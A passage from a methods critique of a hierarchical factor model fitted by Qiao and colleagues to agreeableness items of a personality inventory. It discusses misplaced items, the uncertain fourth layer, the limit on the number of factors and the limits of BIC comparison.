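Some of the misplaced items may not belong where the algorithm put them. The trust factor has two extra items, "Am indifferent to the feelings of others" and "Am not interested in other people's problems", whose loadings on it are only −0.11 and −0.04. When a factor has children, the model requires each of its items to load on one of them, even if the item fits none.

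The algorithm recovered most of the facets without using the inventory's design, which is good evidence that it can find groups in the data. The result is weaker evidence about personality itself, because the designers chose items they expected to go together. The levels above the facets are a new claim. Below the general factor, one factor covers trust, altruism and sympathy, and another covers morality, cooperation and modesty. We can't confirm this division by comparing it with the inventory's design, which has no such intermediate level.

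The fourth layer is the least certain. It splits a factor that covers modesty, cooperation and one morality item. Three of the modesty items load on that factor at 0.68 to 0.86, while the cooperation items load between −0.21 and 0. Qiao and colleagues interpret it as a combination of modesty and weak aggression, but it could also be a modesty factor that the model extends to the cooperation items. With 24 items, the condition for the large-sample proof allows at most ten factors below the general one, and the fitted model has nine, which leaves room for only one more.

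Qiao and colleagues report that their model has a better BIC than three alternatives: one with six correlated facets, and two with a general factor and a single layer below it. However, BIC does not penalise searching through many possible hierarchies on the same answers. Repeating the analysis on people from another country or age group would test whether the intermediate level and the fourth layer are stable.
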